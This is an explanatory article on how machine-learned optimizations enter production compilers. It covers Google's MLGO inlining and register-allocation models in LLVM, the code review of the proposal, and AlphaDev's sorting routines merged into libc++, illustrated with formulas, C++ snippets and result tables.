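# How AI-found optimizations enter production compilers, as embedded models or as reviewed code

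## What are the two routes from an AI-found optimization to production code?

A compiler translates source code, written in a language such as C++, into instructions that a processor can execute. Most compilers also optimize the program, rewriting it to run faster or take up less space without changing its results. For decades engineers worked out these optimizations by hand. More recently they have also used machine learning and other kinds of automated search, and what they find can reach production compilers in two ways. Engineers can build a trained model into the compiler, where it makes a decision each time someone compiles a program. Or they can run the search once, then review and merge the resulting code like any other change.

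### Passes, LLVM IR and heuristics

*LLVM*, Lattner's chapter on the open-source compiler project of that name, describes the usual design of a compiler. A front end reads the source code, checks it for errors and turns it into an internal form. An optimizer improves that form, and a back end turns the result into instructions for one kind of processor.

In LLVM the internal form is LLVM IR ("intermediate representation"), a small language that resembles assembly code. A C function that returns `a + b` becomes two instructions: `%tmp1 = add i32 %a, %b`, which adds two 32-bit integers, and `ret i32 %tmp1`, which returns the sum. LLVM's reference manual lists three versions of the language: a data structure in memory, a compact file format and readable text. The text version matters for review because an engineer can compare code side by side before and after an optimization.

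The optimizer is a sequence of passes, stages that each analyse or rewrite the program. Lattner counts 67 passes at the highest standard optimization setting in a 2010 release of Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, and none at the setting that turns optimization off.

Many passes cannot find the best choice in a reasonable time. *MLGO* (Trofin, Qian and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Google's framework for putting trained models into LLVM, notes that these problems are often NP-hard, so in practice the search for the best answer may take exponentially longer as the program grows. Compilers therefore rely on heuristics, which are hand-written rules that quickly make a good choice, though not necessarily the best one.

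### Three optimizations

Inlining replaces a function call with the body of the called function. Suppose `square(x)` returns `x * x`, and another function returns `square(3)`. After inlining, the second function returns `3 * 3`, and a later pass reduces that to 9. If nothing else calls `square`, the compiler can delete it.

Inlining also copies code, so it can make a program larger. Trofin and colleagues calculate the saving as the caller's size before inlining, minus its size afterwards, plus the size of the called function if the compiler can delete it. Suppose inlining a 30-byte function into a 100-byte caller produces a 118-byte caller. The program shrinks by 12 bytes if the compiler can then delete the called function, but grows by 18 if another function still calls it. The inliner has to estimate these sizes because it works on LLVM IR, and the true size in bytes exists only after the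 back end has run. Its choices also depend on each other. In *MLGO*, Google's announcement of the framework, Qian and Trofin (2022) give the example of a function `foo` that calls `bar`, which calls `baz`. The code gets smaller only if the compiler inlines both calls.

LLVM's standard heuristic estimates the cost of the function body as it would look after inlining and clean-up, and compares the estimate with a threshold. The threshold depends on factors such as how often the program is likely to make the call. Certain kinds of function get bonuses, and the compiler sometimes defers a decision because a better one may be available further along the chain of calls. Engineers have tuned the heuristic for years.

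Register allocation decides which values stay in the processor's registers, the few storage slots that instructions can use directly, and which go to memory. In Qian and Trofin's example there are three registers. When the program no longer needs the value `x`, the compiler reuses its register for `t`. Then `q` needs a register and none is free, so the compiler evicts `z`, keeping it in memory during an instruction that does not need it and loading it back later. Each move to or from memory adds instructions that take time, so a good choice of what to evict makes the program faster.

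A peephole optimization replaces a short pattern of instructions with a more efficient equivalent. For example, multiplying an integer by 8 gives the same result as shifting its binary digits three places to the left, and the shift is usually faster. Lattner gives another example from LLVM's source, which replaces `X - X` with 0. He warns that such identities may fail for floating-point numbers, and this one does, because infinity minus infinity is not zero. Most of LLVM's peephole rules are in a pass called InstCombine. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this pass has more than 50,000 lines of C++.

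### Legality and profitability

The floating-point trap concerns legality, which is whether a transformation preserves what the program does. Profitability is whether a legal transformation makes the program faster or smaller. Inlining `square` is legal everywhere in the example above but profitable only in some places.

LLVM's *Machine Learning* guide describes separating the decisions that preserve correctness from those that only optimize, and LLVM's developers use models only for the second kind. The inliner follows this approach in *MLInlineAdvisor.cpp*, the source file that connects it to a model. The compiler first excludes any function that the programmer has marked as never to be inlined, any function that calls itself, and any call that it cannot inline for reasons of correctness. It also inlines the mandatory cases without using the model. It uses the model only to decide whether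 to inline each remaining call.

A bad answer therefore produces a larger or slower program that still computes the right results. Excessive inlining can also leave later compiler passes with far more code to process, so the same source file has a check that tracks the program's total size and stops optional inlining once growth passes a set limit.

A peephole rule has no such protection around it. The rule is itself the transformation, so somebody has to show that it is legal. Liao and colleagues write each rule as a precondition, a pattern and a replacement:

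$$\text{PowerOfTwo}(C) \models x \times C \Rightarrow x \ll \log_2(C)$$

If C is a power of two, the compiler may replace x times C with x shifted left by log₂ C places. The rule is wrong without this precondition, since no single shift multiplies a number by 6, for example.

Other rules are much harder to judge by eye. One of their examples replaces ((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 with (x AND 94) XOR 53, where XOR and AND act on the numbers' binary digits. The replacement is correct because AND distributes over XOR: 173 AND 94 is 12, and 12 XOR 57 is 53. The same reasoning gives a general rule for any three constants, in which the compiler calculates the fourth. Each use of the rule saves an instruction.

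Engineers can check such a rule with Alive2, which translates the question into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Alive2 checks that, for every input on which the original code has a defined meaning, the replacement gives the same result and adds no undefined behaviour (cases in which the language does not define the outcome). This proof does not show whether the replacement improves the code. To estimate that, engineers either assign each instruction a fixed weight and add up the weights or, more accurately, run the code through a simulator of a particular processor.

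A new library routine, such as one that sorts a short list, needs a correctness proof or thorough testing, just as a rewrite rule does, because nothing else in the system guarantees that it works correctly. Limiting models to judging whether a transformation is profitable is also a design choice. A model that wrote the transformed code itself would need the same checks as a rewrite rule.

### What separates a learned policy from a fixed artifact

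An AI-found optimization can enter production code as a learned policy or a fixed artifact. A learned policy is a trained model that stays inside the compiler, which uses it to make a choice each time someone compiles a program. A fixed artifact is code or a rewrite rule that a search produced and engineers merged as ordinary source, after which nobody needs the search tool. A readable rule found by a search is a fixed artifact even if the compiler uses it to make a choice at every compilation, because the rule is not a trained model with numerical weights.

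MLGO's inlining model is a learned policy. The sorting routines from AlphaDev, Google DeepMind's reinforcement-learning system, are fixed artifacts, and so are the rewrite rules that engineers derive from the output of Souper. Souper is a superoptimizer, a tool that searches for a more efficient equivalent of a given instruction sequence.

Fixing a model's weights at release does not change the result of the test, because the network still makes the choice. Trofin and colleagues ruled out training inside a working compiler, partly because the same source code might then compile differently from one day to the next. The file format does not change the result either. In *mlgo AOT*, a proposal to LLVM's developers, mtrofin describes one way of building these models into the compiler, which generates C++ files with the weights written in as literal numbers. Although these files are source code,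 a person still cannot review them the way engineers review a heuristic.

A fixed artifact also doesn't need to come from machine learning. AlphaDev learned by trial and error. Liao and colleagues' LPG uses a language model to widen one concrete peephole optimization into a general rule, then checks the result with Alive2. Hydra, an earlier tool for the same job, is built on Souper. It searches systematically through candidate rules and checks them with a solver, without any learning, so its results are "AI-found" only in a loose sense. In tests by LPG's own developers on 81 integer optimizations within both tools' scope, LPG generalized 74 and Hydra 35. But both tools produce rules in the same form, with a precondition, a pattern and a replacement, and a reviewer can check a rule without knowing which tool produced it.

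### One inlining choice, made both ways

Suppose the compiler is trying to make a program small and reaches a call to a short helper function. The model that Trofin and colleagues described receives eleven numbers about the call. They include how many places use the helper (say 1), how many basic blocks it contains (say 2), how many of the arguments are constants (say 1), and an estimate of the cost of inlining (say 15). A basic block is a stretch of code with no branches inside it. Other numbers describe the caller and the program's whole call graph.

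The compiler puts these numbers in a list, or vector. The network multiplies the vector by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, does the same in the next layer, and returns 1 for "inline" or 0 for "do not inline". The networks in the paper had two hidden layers, of 40 and 20 units. If every unit takes input from the whole layer before it, the two layers have 1,240 weights in total.

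An invented C++ condition could give the same answer for this call:

```cpp
bool shouldInline(const Call &C) {
  if (C.CalleeUsers == 1)
    return C.CostEstimate < 200;
  return C.CalleeBlocks <= 2 && C.CostEstimate < 20;
}
```

A reviewer can follow this in a minute. The first test sets a generous limit because a function with a single user may disappear after inlining. The reviewer might ask where the 200 came from, try 150 instead, or add a short LLVM IR file to the test suite with the expected result. A careful reviewer might also notice that the compiler cannot delete the function if code in another file can call it, in which case the generous limit is unjustified.

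A reviewer can read the names of the network's inputs, the code that computes them and the arrangement of the layers, but the weights can't be reviewed this way. Trofin and colleagues stored them as binary data because comparing old and new weights line by line is of little use, and nobody can sensibly correct one by hand. The reviewer therefore has to judge the model by compiling a large collection of programs and measuring the results. Trofin and colleagues gave up on making the policy comprehensible to people because they expected a model to combine more program properties than engineers could in a hand-written rule.

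Ordinary software tests cover only the connection between compiler and model. For example, *Add TOSA -> EmitC tests for MLGO mock models* (Ghiban, 2026) includes a stand-in for the inlining model that accepts forty named inputs, ignores them all and always returns 1. This works well for testing whether a model compiles, but it doesn't show whether the real model chooses well.

Still, the four-line condition makes the fixed route look better than it is. LLVM's actual inlining heuristic has many interacting parts. Peephole rules are readable, but Liao and colleagues cite earlier studies that found peephole optimizers among the most error-prone parts of a compiler. They also quote an LLVM maintainer who said he did not know how to generalize one proposed rule.

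| | Learned policy | Fixed artifact |
|---|---|---|
| What ships | A compiler that contains the network and its weights | A compiler or library that contains some extra lines of ordinary code |
| Who can change it | People with the training tools and a suitable collection of programs; others can replace the model or switch it off | Any contributor whose patch passes review |
| What a rebuild needs | The model file, a tool that converts it to native code or C++, and the normal build; new weights also need a training run | The normal build |
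| How to repair a fault | Retrain with the failing program included, or add a missing input; meanwhile, go back to an older model or the heuristic | Correct or revert the code and add a test |

LLVM does not include the training tools because they depend on too much outside machine-learning software. Someone with only the LLVM source can therefore rebuild a compiler around an existing model but cannot produce a new model. mtrofin's proposal would put the weights in a separate file, so a user could load new ones through a command-line option without rebuilding the compiler, as long as the network's structure stayed the same.

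The two routes differ most in repair when a fault is holding up a release. With a heuristic, an engineer can adjust a threshold, add an inlining instruction to the program's source, or disable the optimization for one file. Trofin and colleagues note that the last two remedies also work for a learned policy. They also suggest training a special policy on the troublesome file alone, which they thought feasible within a day on one workstation. However, they said in 2021 that they had less experience repairing policies than creating them. A fixed artifact is usually easier to repair, but its faults can be much worse, because an illegal rewrite rule makes a correct program compute wrong answers, and users may not notice for some time.

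## How does a learned policy get into a compiler, and who runs one?

In MLGO, a network takes over one decision in LLVM's inlining pass. The pass still visits the calls in the same order and copies function bodies with the same code. Google's engineers had to separate that decision from the surrounding code before they could put a network there.

### The hook and its inputs

Trofin and colleagues put the inlining decision behind an interface called `InlineAdvisor`. At each call, the pass gets a yes or no through this interface, and the rest of the pass works the same way whatever produced the answer. By default, the answer comes from LLVM's existing heuristic. The command-line flag `-enable-ml-inliner` selects a network instead, if the compiler contains one. Because the decision is isolated, *Magellan* (2026), a project that evolves C++ heuristics, could later use it to test a direct replacement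 for the network.

The compiler must reduce each call and its surroundings to the network's eleven inputs, a step called feature extraction. In principle the best choice depends on the whole call graph, but reprocessing the graph at every call could take too long for a general-purpose compiler.

Finding the right inputs took some trial and error, which Trofin described in *a practical mechanism for applying Machine Learning for optimization policies in LLVM* (2020), the mailing-list thread where he proposed the change to LLVM's developers. The team first checked whether a network could learn to imitate the existing heuristic. With the first set of inputs, the two often disagreed. Agreement rose above 99% after the team added the call's "height", the length of the longest chain of calls from that point to the bottom of the call graph. They also removed the sizes of the two functions in LLVM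 IR, which added noise.

One of the remaining inputs is the heuristic's inlining cost estimate, before the heuristic compares it with a threshold. The learned policy therefore doesn't replace all of the hand-written code. Engineers still have to maintain the cost estimate, and changing it also changes the network's input.

### Training

Nobody knows which calls in a large program the compiler should have inlined, so the network can't learn from a list of correct answers. Trofin and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying decisions and measuring the results. They first trained the network to copy the heuristic's decisions, so that it started with a reasonably good policy rather than random weights, and then tried to improve that policy.

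Training required a corpus, a large collection of LLVM IR files saved just before inlining. A worker process takes a file from the corpus and uses the current network to decide which calls to inline. The compiler logs the network's inputs and decision for each call. The worker then runs the remaining passes and the back end and measures the size of the machine code. The trainer uses the logs and sizes to adjust the network's weights, then sends the new network out for another round.

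It is hard to tell how much each decision contributed, because a file may contain thousands of calls but has only one size to measure. In the 2020 version, the team trained a second model to estimate a function's final size from its LLVM IR, so that each decision could have its own reward. Owen Anderson, a developer who replied to the proposal, asked why they didn't finish the compilation and measure the size. Trofin answered that their training algorithm, a deep Q-network, needed a reward after every action, and that they were considering alternatives.

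By 2021 the team had switched to a method that needs only the total. It belongs to a family called policy gradient. After a batch of runs, the trainer changes the weights in proportion to:

$$\text{average over runs of}\quad (R-B)\;\nabla_\theta\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the sum covers every decision t in one run. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make those decisions more likely. The term π(a|s) is the probability that the network makes decision a when it receives inputs s. R is the total number of bytes that inlining saved in the file, and B is a baseline, which the team could set to the saving under the old heuristic.

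Suppose the heuristic's decisions save 100 KB in some file. If the network saves 104 KB, R − B is positive, and the trainer makes every decision in that run slightly more likely. If it saves only 97 KB, every decision becomes slightly less likely. Some decisions in the good run were bad, and the trainer rewards them too. Over many runs this mostly averages out, because good decisions turn up more often in good runs. Trofin and colleagues acknowledge that training this way needs more data and may end with a worse model.

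They also tried evolution strategies, a simpler method. The trainer makes several copies of the network, adds small random changes to the weights of each copy, and compiles with all of them. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that produced smaller programs:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

In this formula εᵢ is the random change to copy i, σ sets how large the changes are, F is the saving the altered network achieves, n is the number of copies, and α sets how far the weights move. The method needs no log of individual decisions, so engineers can apply it to other compiler problems with less work. But it took more than 20 times as much computing to reach a policy of similar quality.

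Training took little compute by the standards of machine learning. For the 2020 model, Trofin reported about 15 minutes of compiling on the equivalent of a few hundred processor threads, followed by about 30 minutes of training on one 36-core machine. The corpus held about 25,000 files from an internal Google application. Rounds after the first brought no improvement. Yundi Qian, who worked on the machine-learning side, suspected that the inputs and the reward were not good enough for the network to learn more.

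### From a trained network to part of clang

The trainer saves the finished network in the format used by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. When someone builds LLVM with the model, a TensorFlow tool translates the network into machine code and a small header file, and the build includes both in clang. The rest of the compiler can then call the network like any other C function. People need TensorFlow to build this compiler but not to use it. According to LLVM's *Machine Learning* guide, the developers are working on a replacement that needs no outside software, the C++ generator from the *mlgo AOT* proposal.

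In release mode, the network does the same amount of arithmetic for every call, so its memory use doesn't grow with the program. Its fixed weights also keep the output consistent from one build to the next. Large projects depend on this consistency because they save time by recompiling only the files that have changed.

Engineers who train models use development mode instead. In this mode, the compiler loads a network from a file named on the command line, so engineers can try a new one without rebuilding clang. The compiler also writes the logs the trainer needs. Networks in training make some choices at random, because a policy that always repeated its current best choice would never find a better one. Trofin and colleagues warn that engineers must remove this randomness before shipping a model and then measure its quality again.

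Compilers and models change at different speeds, so LLVM allows the compiler to compute inputs that an older model doesn't have. According to LLVM's guide, the compiler stores those values in a spare area of memory and the model runs without them. Engineers can therefore add an input to the compiler first and train a model that uses it later. To remove an input, they must first train a model that works without it, and only then delete the code that computes it.

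### The April 2020 proposal

Trofin sent the proposal to LLVM's mailing list on 8 April 2020. He offered the inlining model as an optional part of the LLVM build. He reported programs 1.5–6% smaller than with `-Oz`, the compiler setting that aims for the smallest code. The model added about 115 KB (0.08%) to the size of clang and about 300 KB to its memory use.

It also slowed the inliner by about 10% on one large file. Almost all of the extra time went into computing the inputs, and very little into the network itself. Inlining usually takes 10–15% of total compile time, so the effect on the whole is small:

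$$0.10\times 10\%=1\%\qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.10\times 15\%=1.5\%$$

In his summary, Trofin gave a looser figure, "under 5%". He didn't explain the margin, but some caution made sense because the 10% covers only the inliner, and different inlining decisions can leave later passes with more or less code to process. In 2021 Trofin and colleagues put the net increase in compile time at 1%.

The size results varied more than the summary suggested, according to figures for each program in the day's messages, which Trofin later reposted. On 44 programs, most of them internal to Google, the model saved between 0.72% and 6.32%, with most savings between 3% and 4%. On SPEC2006, a standard set of benchmark programs, it saved only 0.72% in total. Thirteen of the 19 SPEC programs became smaller and six became larger, by up to 2.32%.

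In the SPEC results, programs as different as `bzip2`, which compresses files, and `lbm`, which simulates fluids, each shrank by between 34,000 and 35,000 bytes, and several others came close. Much of the saving probably came from library code that the build copied into all of these programs, not from the benchmarks themselves. If so, the percentages for small programs are weak evidence of how well the model handles new code. The larger programs are a better test, and their results were mixed. `gcc` and `perlbench` grew by more than 1%, while `gobmk` shrank by 0.21%.

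Trofin also mentioned that the SPEC programs ran 1.75% faster overall, although he had trained the model only for size. This figure deserves little weight because the total score went from 5.7 to 5.8, the smallest change that a score with one decimal place can show. Trofin said he had only wanted to rule out a serious slowdown.

### What the reviewers asked for

The first replies to the proposal were friendly. Tsung-Yu Hsieh, who had tried reinforcement learning for register allocation in LLVM two years earlier, welcomed it and hoped to work with the team.

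Adrian Prantl at Apple raised the most important doubt about the results. He could easily believe that a model trained on SPEC2006 would do very well on SPEC2006, but he asked whether it would work on other programs, or whether Google meant people to train a separate compiler for each program. Trofin replied that the training files came from an internal search application, that only about 20 of the 25,000 were shared with LLVM, and that none came from SPEC. He wanted to avoid a separate compiler for each program. He hoped for general models that, like heuristics, would be good enough for most people, with retraining as an optional extra. His colleague David Li added that users could still train for a single program.

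This answer addresses the worst case, in which a model merely memorizes its training programs. It doesn't show that one model suits everyone. The training code came from a single company, and the SPEC results were much weaker than those on Google's own software.

Aditya Kumar compiled very large programs on machines with more than 64 GB of memory, using link-time optimization, which lets the compiler optimize across source files. He asked whether the model's overhead would be acceptable for those builds. Trofin told him that the 300 KB overhead was fixed, on top of about 46 MB in a small test, and that the compiler did no learning while it ran. But the team had neither trained nor tested the model with link-time optimization.

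Johannes Doerfert wanted LLVM's developers to build shared data structures and tools, so that each new use of machine learning would not need its own. Kumar and Trofin agreed, and Trofin expected the common parts to become clear after a few more cases.

The most detailed criticism came in the code review, *Machine Learned policy for inlining -Oz* (2020). David Blaikie objected to how the patch switched the machine-learning code on and off at build time. The patch contained two versions of some components, and any one build would compile only one of them, so a developer who changed the shared interface would have to build LLVM in different ways to check that both still worked. Blaikie preferred a smaller boundary, with the machine-learning code in a separate library that the build would include whenever TensorFlow was available. Users could then choose an implementation with a flag.

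Trofin agreed at once, and the 2021 design works much like this. Blaikie wanted optional code to stay testable, and he would have raised the same concern about any large outside dependency. In these exchanges nobody objected to a network making the decision, or asked how a reviewer could check its weights. The developers insisted that people who didn't want the model should be able to ignore it. Trofin had offered that from the start, which probably made the change much easier to accept.

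### Register allocation

In *MLGO Regalloc* (November 2021), Brevdo, Li and colleagues proposed the second model, a learned policy for choosing which value to evict from a register. They reported 0.3–1.5% more queries per second on selected Google data-centre applications. The baseline builds already used link-time optimization and recordings of how earlier versions had run.

Gains this small matter only at a large scale. If the processor limits a service, a gain of 1.5% lets about 985 machines do the work of 1,000, and a gain of 0.3% saves three machines in every thousand. That is worthwhile for a company with a huge number of servers, but it may not justify the effort of obtaining a model for someone compiling a program to run on a laptop.

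The team introduced the change in stages. The first patch only moved the eviction decision behind an interface, as they had done for inlining, and left the compiler's behaviour unchanged. Later patches added support for training, then for shipping a finished model. The new code could be fairly small because it reused the tools from the inlining project, which was roughly what Doerfert had asked for. Brevdo and colleagues also pointed out that another developer had already used the inlining interface to replay recorded inlining decisions without machine learning.

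Training for speed is harder than training for size because running times vary from one run to the next, while file size is exact. Google avoided this problem by not timing programs during training. According to Qian and Trofin, Google based the reward on how much the allocator reduced inefficiencies such as the extra instructions that move values to and from memory. They then used the queries-per-second figures to check that a better score meant faster programs.

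### Where Google uses the models

By July 2022 both models were in production. Qian and Trofin named Fuchsia, Google's open-source operating system, as the first project to use the inlining model, which made its compiled C++ files 6.3% smaller. Fuchsia was a good first choice because it has to fit on devices with little storage. The register-allocation model went into Google's large data-centre applications, where the gain had lasted for months.

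Trofin and colleagues also tested how quickly a model goes out of date. On a set of Google programs, the inlining model initially saved between 3% and 7%. Three months later, after both the programs and the compiler had changed, the savings on the same programs were only slightly smaller. This matters because the team regarded frequent retraining as an obstacle to adoption. Three months is a short time for a compiler, though, and an organization that keeps the same release for several years would want a longer test.

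Chrome came later, and the abstract of *ML Guided Optimizations in LLVM*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, lists it with Fuchsia among the open-source projects on which the team had trained its policies. The talk also covered the obstacles that had kept machine learning from spreading further in compilers.

Google obtained all these results by measuring its own software. It has published its training code and a demonstration using public programs, so outsiders can repeat the method but not the data-centre measurements.

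### Adding a description of the code itself

The eleven inputs count things such as blocks, callers and constant arguments. They contain little about what a function does. Two functions with the same number of blocks can give the network very similar inputs, even if one does arithmetic and the other mostly moves data in memory.

*Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings* (VenkataKeerthy, 2025) proposed filling this gap with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent things so that similar things get similar lists. IR2Vec has one for each kind of instruction, type and operand in LLVM IR, about 64 in all. Its developers train them beforehand by hiding part of an instruction and predicting what is missing. During compilation, the compiler looks up the numbers for each instruction and combines them into one list for the whole function, so it doesn't have to run a neural network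 to describe the function.

To test the idea, VenkataKeerthy trained two inlining models on about 50,000 files from a Google data-centre program, one with only the existing inputs and one with the embeddings as well. The baseline was `-Os`, a setting that reduces size less aggressively than `-Oz`. The table shows each program's machine-code size, with the change from `-Os` in brackets for the model that used only the existing inputs.

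| Program | `-Os` | Existing MLGO inputs | With IR2Vec added | Saving over `-Os` | Saving over existing MLGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal 1 | 121.3 MB | 117.1 MB (−3.5%) | 116.1 MB | 4.29% | 0.85% |
| Internal 2 | 721.7 MB | 714.5 MB (−1.0%) | 698.5 MB | 3.21% | 2.24% |
| clang | 116 MB | 113.5 MB (−2.2%) | 111.6 MB | 3.79% | 1.67% |
| opt | 101.9 MB | 103.04 MB (+1.1%) | 99.1 MB | 2.75% | 3.82% |

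The embeddings helped in all four programs. In the last row, the model that used only the existing inputs made `opt`, LLVM's tool for running optimization passes, larger than the heuristic did. In the 2020 tests, `opt` had shown the largest saving, 6.32%. The two experiments used different models, compiler versions and settings, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a good result for a program in one version doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. IR2Vec's largest gain over the existing model, 3.82%, came partly from reversing the increase in `opt`'s size. For the first internal program, IR2Vec did not improve total file size over the existing model once the team had stripped out the debugging information.

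The replies again concerned maintenance. One developer complained that, five years after the first proposal, LLVM's source contained no documentation for any of the MLGO work, and Trofin promised to fix that. Another asked how often the embeddings would need retraining. VenkataKeerthy thought that old ones should remain usable but that ideally his team would retrain them for every LLVM release. That could be a burden, because new embeddings change the numbers that the inlining network receives, so the network would probably need retraining too.

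A third developer worried, much as Doerfert had in 2020, that LLVM would end up with many incompatible ways of connecting to machine-learning tools. VenkataKeerthy's approach avoided most of this problem because it needed no outside library. LLVM's guide now documents IR2Vec as part of the compiler, along with a version for the later, processor-specific form of the code that the register allocator handles.

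### Who runs one in 2026

As of February 2026, LLVM's guide listed two heuristics that a model can replace: inlining for size and eviction in register allocation. Google had the same two in 2021. In the original proposal, Trofin planned to work on inlining for speed next, but it isn't on the list.

Neither model is active by default. Whoever builds LLVM has to install TensorFlow and tell the build where to find both it and a trained model. In 2021 the project kept an inlining model in its own source repository, but under the current instructions the builder supplies a directory or web address for the model. The user must then select the model with a flag when compiling a program. A clang built with the standard options therefore contains no trained network and uses the heuristics. The same should be true of the prebuilt copies that most people download, unless the packager added a model.

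The production users that LLVM's MLGO developers have named all belong to Google. In the 2025 discussion, Ryan Mitchell, who works on AMD's compiler for graphics processors, offered to help bring more of the machine-learning tools into LLVM and planned to join the project's meetings. This shows interest outside Google but falls well short of running a model in production. Other companies could be using a learned policy, since anybody can build a modified clang without announcing it. But nothing suggests wide use, and a typical C++ programmer who compiles with clang today is not using one.

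Oracle's GraalVM Native Image, which compiles Java programs into standalone executables, is a likely counterexample outside LLVM. Oracle reportedly ships it with a learned model on by default, first GraalSP and later GraalNN. The model predicts a profile, which is a record of how often a program takes each of its possible paths. Compilers use profiles to decide where optimization is worth the effort. Normally a developer has to run the program to record a profile, and many never do, so the compiler can use the predicted one instead. As with MLGO, a wrong prediction should only make the compiled program slower or larger.

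As a single vendor, Oracle could take this step before LLVM did because it decides what goes into its own product. It can train the model, test it with each release and fix it when a customer complains, and customers never have to handle the training tools. LLVM is a shared project that many organizations build for themselves, often for different processors and with different priorities. If its developers switched a model on for everyone, they would need to agree on whose programs to train it on and who would retrain it. Google is in a similar position to Oracle when it compiles Fuchsia or its data-centre software, since it controls the compiler, the model and the programs.

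## How did AlphaDev's sorting routines get into the C++ standard library, and what became of them?

C++ programmers usually sort a list with `std::sort`, a function in the standard library. LLVM's version of that library, libc++, sorts a long list by repeatedly splitting it into shorter ones, and has special routines for sorting three, four or five elements. One large sort can call these routines thousands of times, so small speedups add up. Google DeepMind used AlphaDev to search for faster versions, and LLVM's developers merged the results as ordinary C++ code in April 2022.

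### Writing assembly code as a game

AlphaDev writes assembly code, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats writing a routine as a single-player game. Sorting needs only a few kinds of instruction. `mov` copies a value, `cmp` compares two values, and a conditional move such as `cmovg` copies a value only if the last comparison had a certain result.

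At step t the player sees the state

$$S_t=\langle P_t,\,Z_t\rangle$$

where P is the program so far and Z is what the registers and memory contain after that program has run on a set of test inputs. A move adds one instruction to the program. The reward depends on how well the outputs match the correct ones and on how fast the program is. The game ends after a fixed number of moves, and one wrong instruction can spoil the whole program.

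Measuring running time is slow, so for some routines the team scored length instead, penalizing each extra instruction. This works for code without branches, which are instructions that can send the processor to a different part of the program. In the team's tests on branch-free routines, length and running time had a correlation of at least 0.98. The correlation did not hold for routines with branches, and was −0.68 for one that sorts up to five elements. For these routines, the team based the reward on measured running time.

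Some rules kept the search manageable. A program had to read memory locations in order, could read and write each location only once, and could not make two comparisons in a row.

The player extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and shogi. A neural network takes the state and returns a probability for each possible next instruction and an estimate of the reward still to come. A tree search uses these outputs to explore promising continuations before it picks an instruction. The network then trains on the finished games. Training took at most two days on up to 16 cores of Google's machine-learning chips, with up to 512 more processes playing games.

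Testing can prove these sorting routines correct, though it can't for most programs. A program that only compares and copies values treats (30, 10, 20) exactly as it treats (3, 1, 2), so only the order of the inputs matters. Counting ties, three values can come in 13 different orders and five values in 541, so the team could test them all. Seven values have 47,293 orders. For these longer routines, Mankowitz and colleagues proved that a branch-free routine that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any input, which reduces the tests for seven elements to 2⁷ = 128.

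### What the search found

The best human-designed routines for such short lists are sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares two elements and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The steps are the same for every input, so the code needs no branches.

In the usual assembly version, each step takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Each element also needs one instruction to load it from memory and one to store it. A network with c steps for n elements therefore takes

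$$4c+2n$$

instructions. This formula reproduces all three of the human benchmarks that Mankowitz and colleagues used.

| Elements | Steps in the network | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 instructions | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 28 instructions | 28 |
| 5 | 9 | 46 instructions | 42 |

A variant of AlphaDev also saved three, two and one instructions on routines for six, seven and eight elements.

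The saving for three elements comes from what the team called the swap move. Once a network has put B and C in order, its remaining two steps place A. The standard version of these steps computes the smallest value as min(A, B, C), but B is no larger than C, so min(A, B) gives the same answer and takes one instruction fewer. A similar saving, the copy move, applies to part of the network for eight elements.

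Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a superoptimizer that makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the improvements. It did not find the best programs from scratch, but when it started from a good sorting network, it matched AlphaDev for three, four and five elements and used less computing. Reinforcement learning was therefore not essential for the routines that went into libc++, since anyone could have supplied a known network as the starting point.

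AlphaDev's advantage was clearer on routines that accept lists of varying length, which need branches. Its routine for up to four elements sorts the first three, then inserts the fourth with a simplified procedure, while the human benchmark picks a separate network for each length. AlphaDev's routines for up to three, four and five elements took about 4–6% less time than the benchmarks. However, the libc++ patch used only the fixed-length routines.

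### From assembly back to C++

libc++ has to work on Intel, AMD and ARM processors, but assembly code for Intel and AMD processors doesn't run on ARM. The team therefore worked out what AlphaDev's programs did and wrote the same steps in C++. For sorting five elements, they chose a 43-instruction version over the 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++.

The code in libc++ is written as templates, which let one piece of source code handle many data types. Reduced to plain integers, the three-element routine in a 2023 copy of LLVM's sorting file looks like this:

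```cpp
// Put x and y in order.
void cond_swap(int &x, int &y) {
  bool r = x < y;
  int t = r ? x : y;
  y = r ? y : x;
  x = t;
}

// Put x, y and z in order if y and z already are.
void partially_sorted_swap(int &x, int &y, int &z) {
  bool r = z < x;
  int t = r ? z : x;
  z = r ? x : z;
  r = t < y;
  x = r ? x : y;
  y = r ? y : t;
}

void sort3(int &a, int &b, int &c) {
  cond_swap(b, c);
  partially_sorted_swap(a, b, c);
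}
```

The expression `r ? x : y` means "x if r is true, otherwise y", and a compiler can often turn it into a conditional move.

For the list (3, 1, 2), the first helper compares 1 with 2 and leaves the list unchanged because they are already in order. The second starts with `x` = 3, `y` = 1 and `z` = 2. Since 2 is less than 3, `t` becomes 2 and `z` becomes 3. Next it compares `t` with `y`. Since 2 is not less than 1, `x` becomes 1 and `y` becomes 2. The result is (1, 2, 3).

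The swap move is in the second-to-last line of that helper. An ordinary network would use `r ? t : y`, which needs a copy of `t`. But `t` can be less than `y` only if `t` is the original `x`, because `z` is never less than `y`. In that case, `x` already holds the right value.

The four-element routine does not use this trick. It is an ordinary sorting network of the kind people have long written by hand, and it calls `cond_swap` five times, on elements 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, then 2 and 3. The five-element routine calls each helper three times. Its three uses of the swap move save three instructions, which accounts for the difference between the benchmark's 46 instructions and the chosen version's 43.

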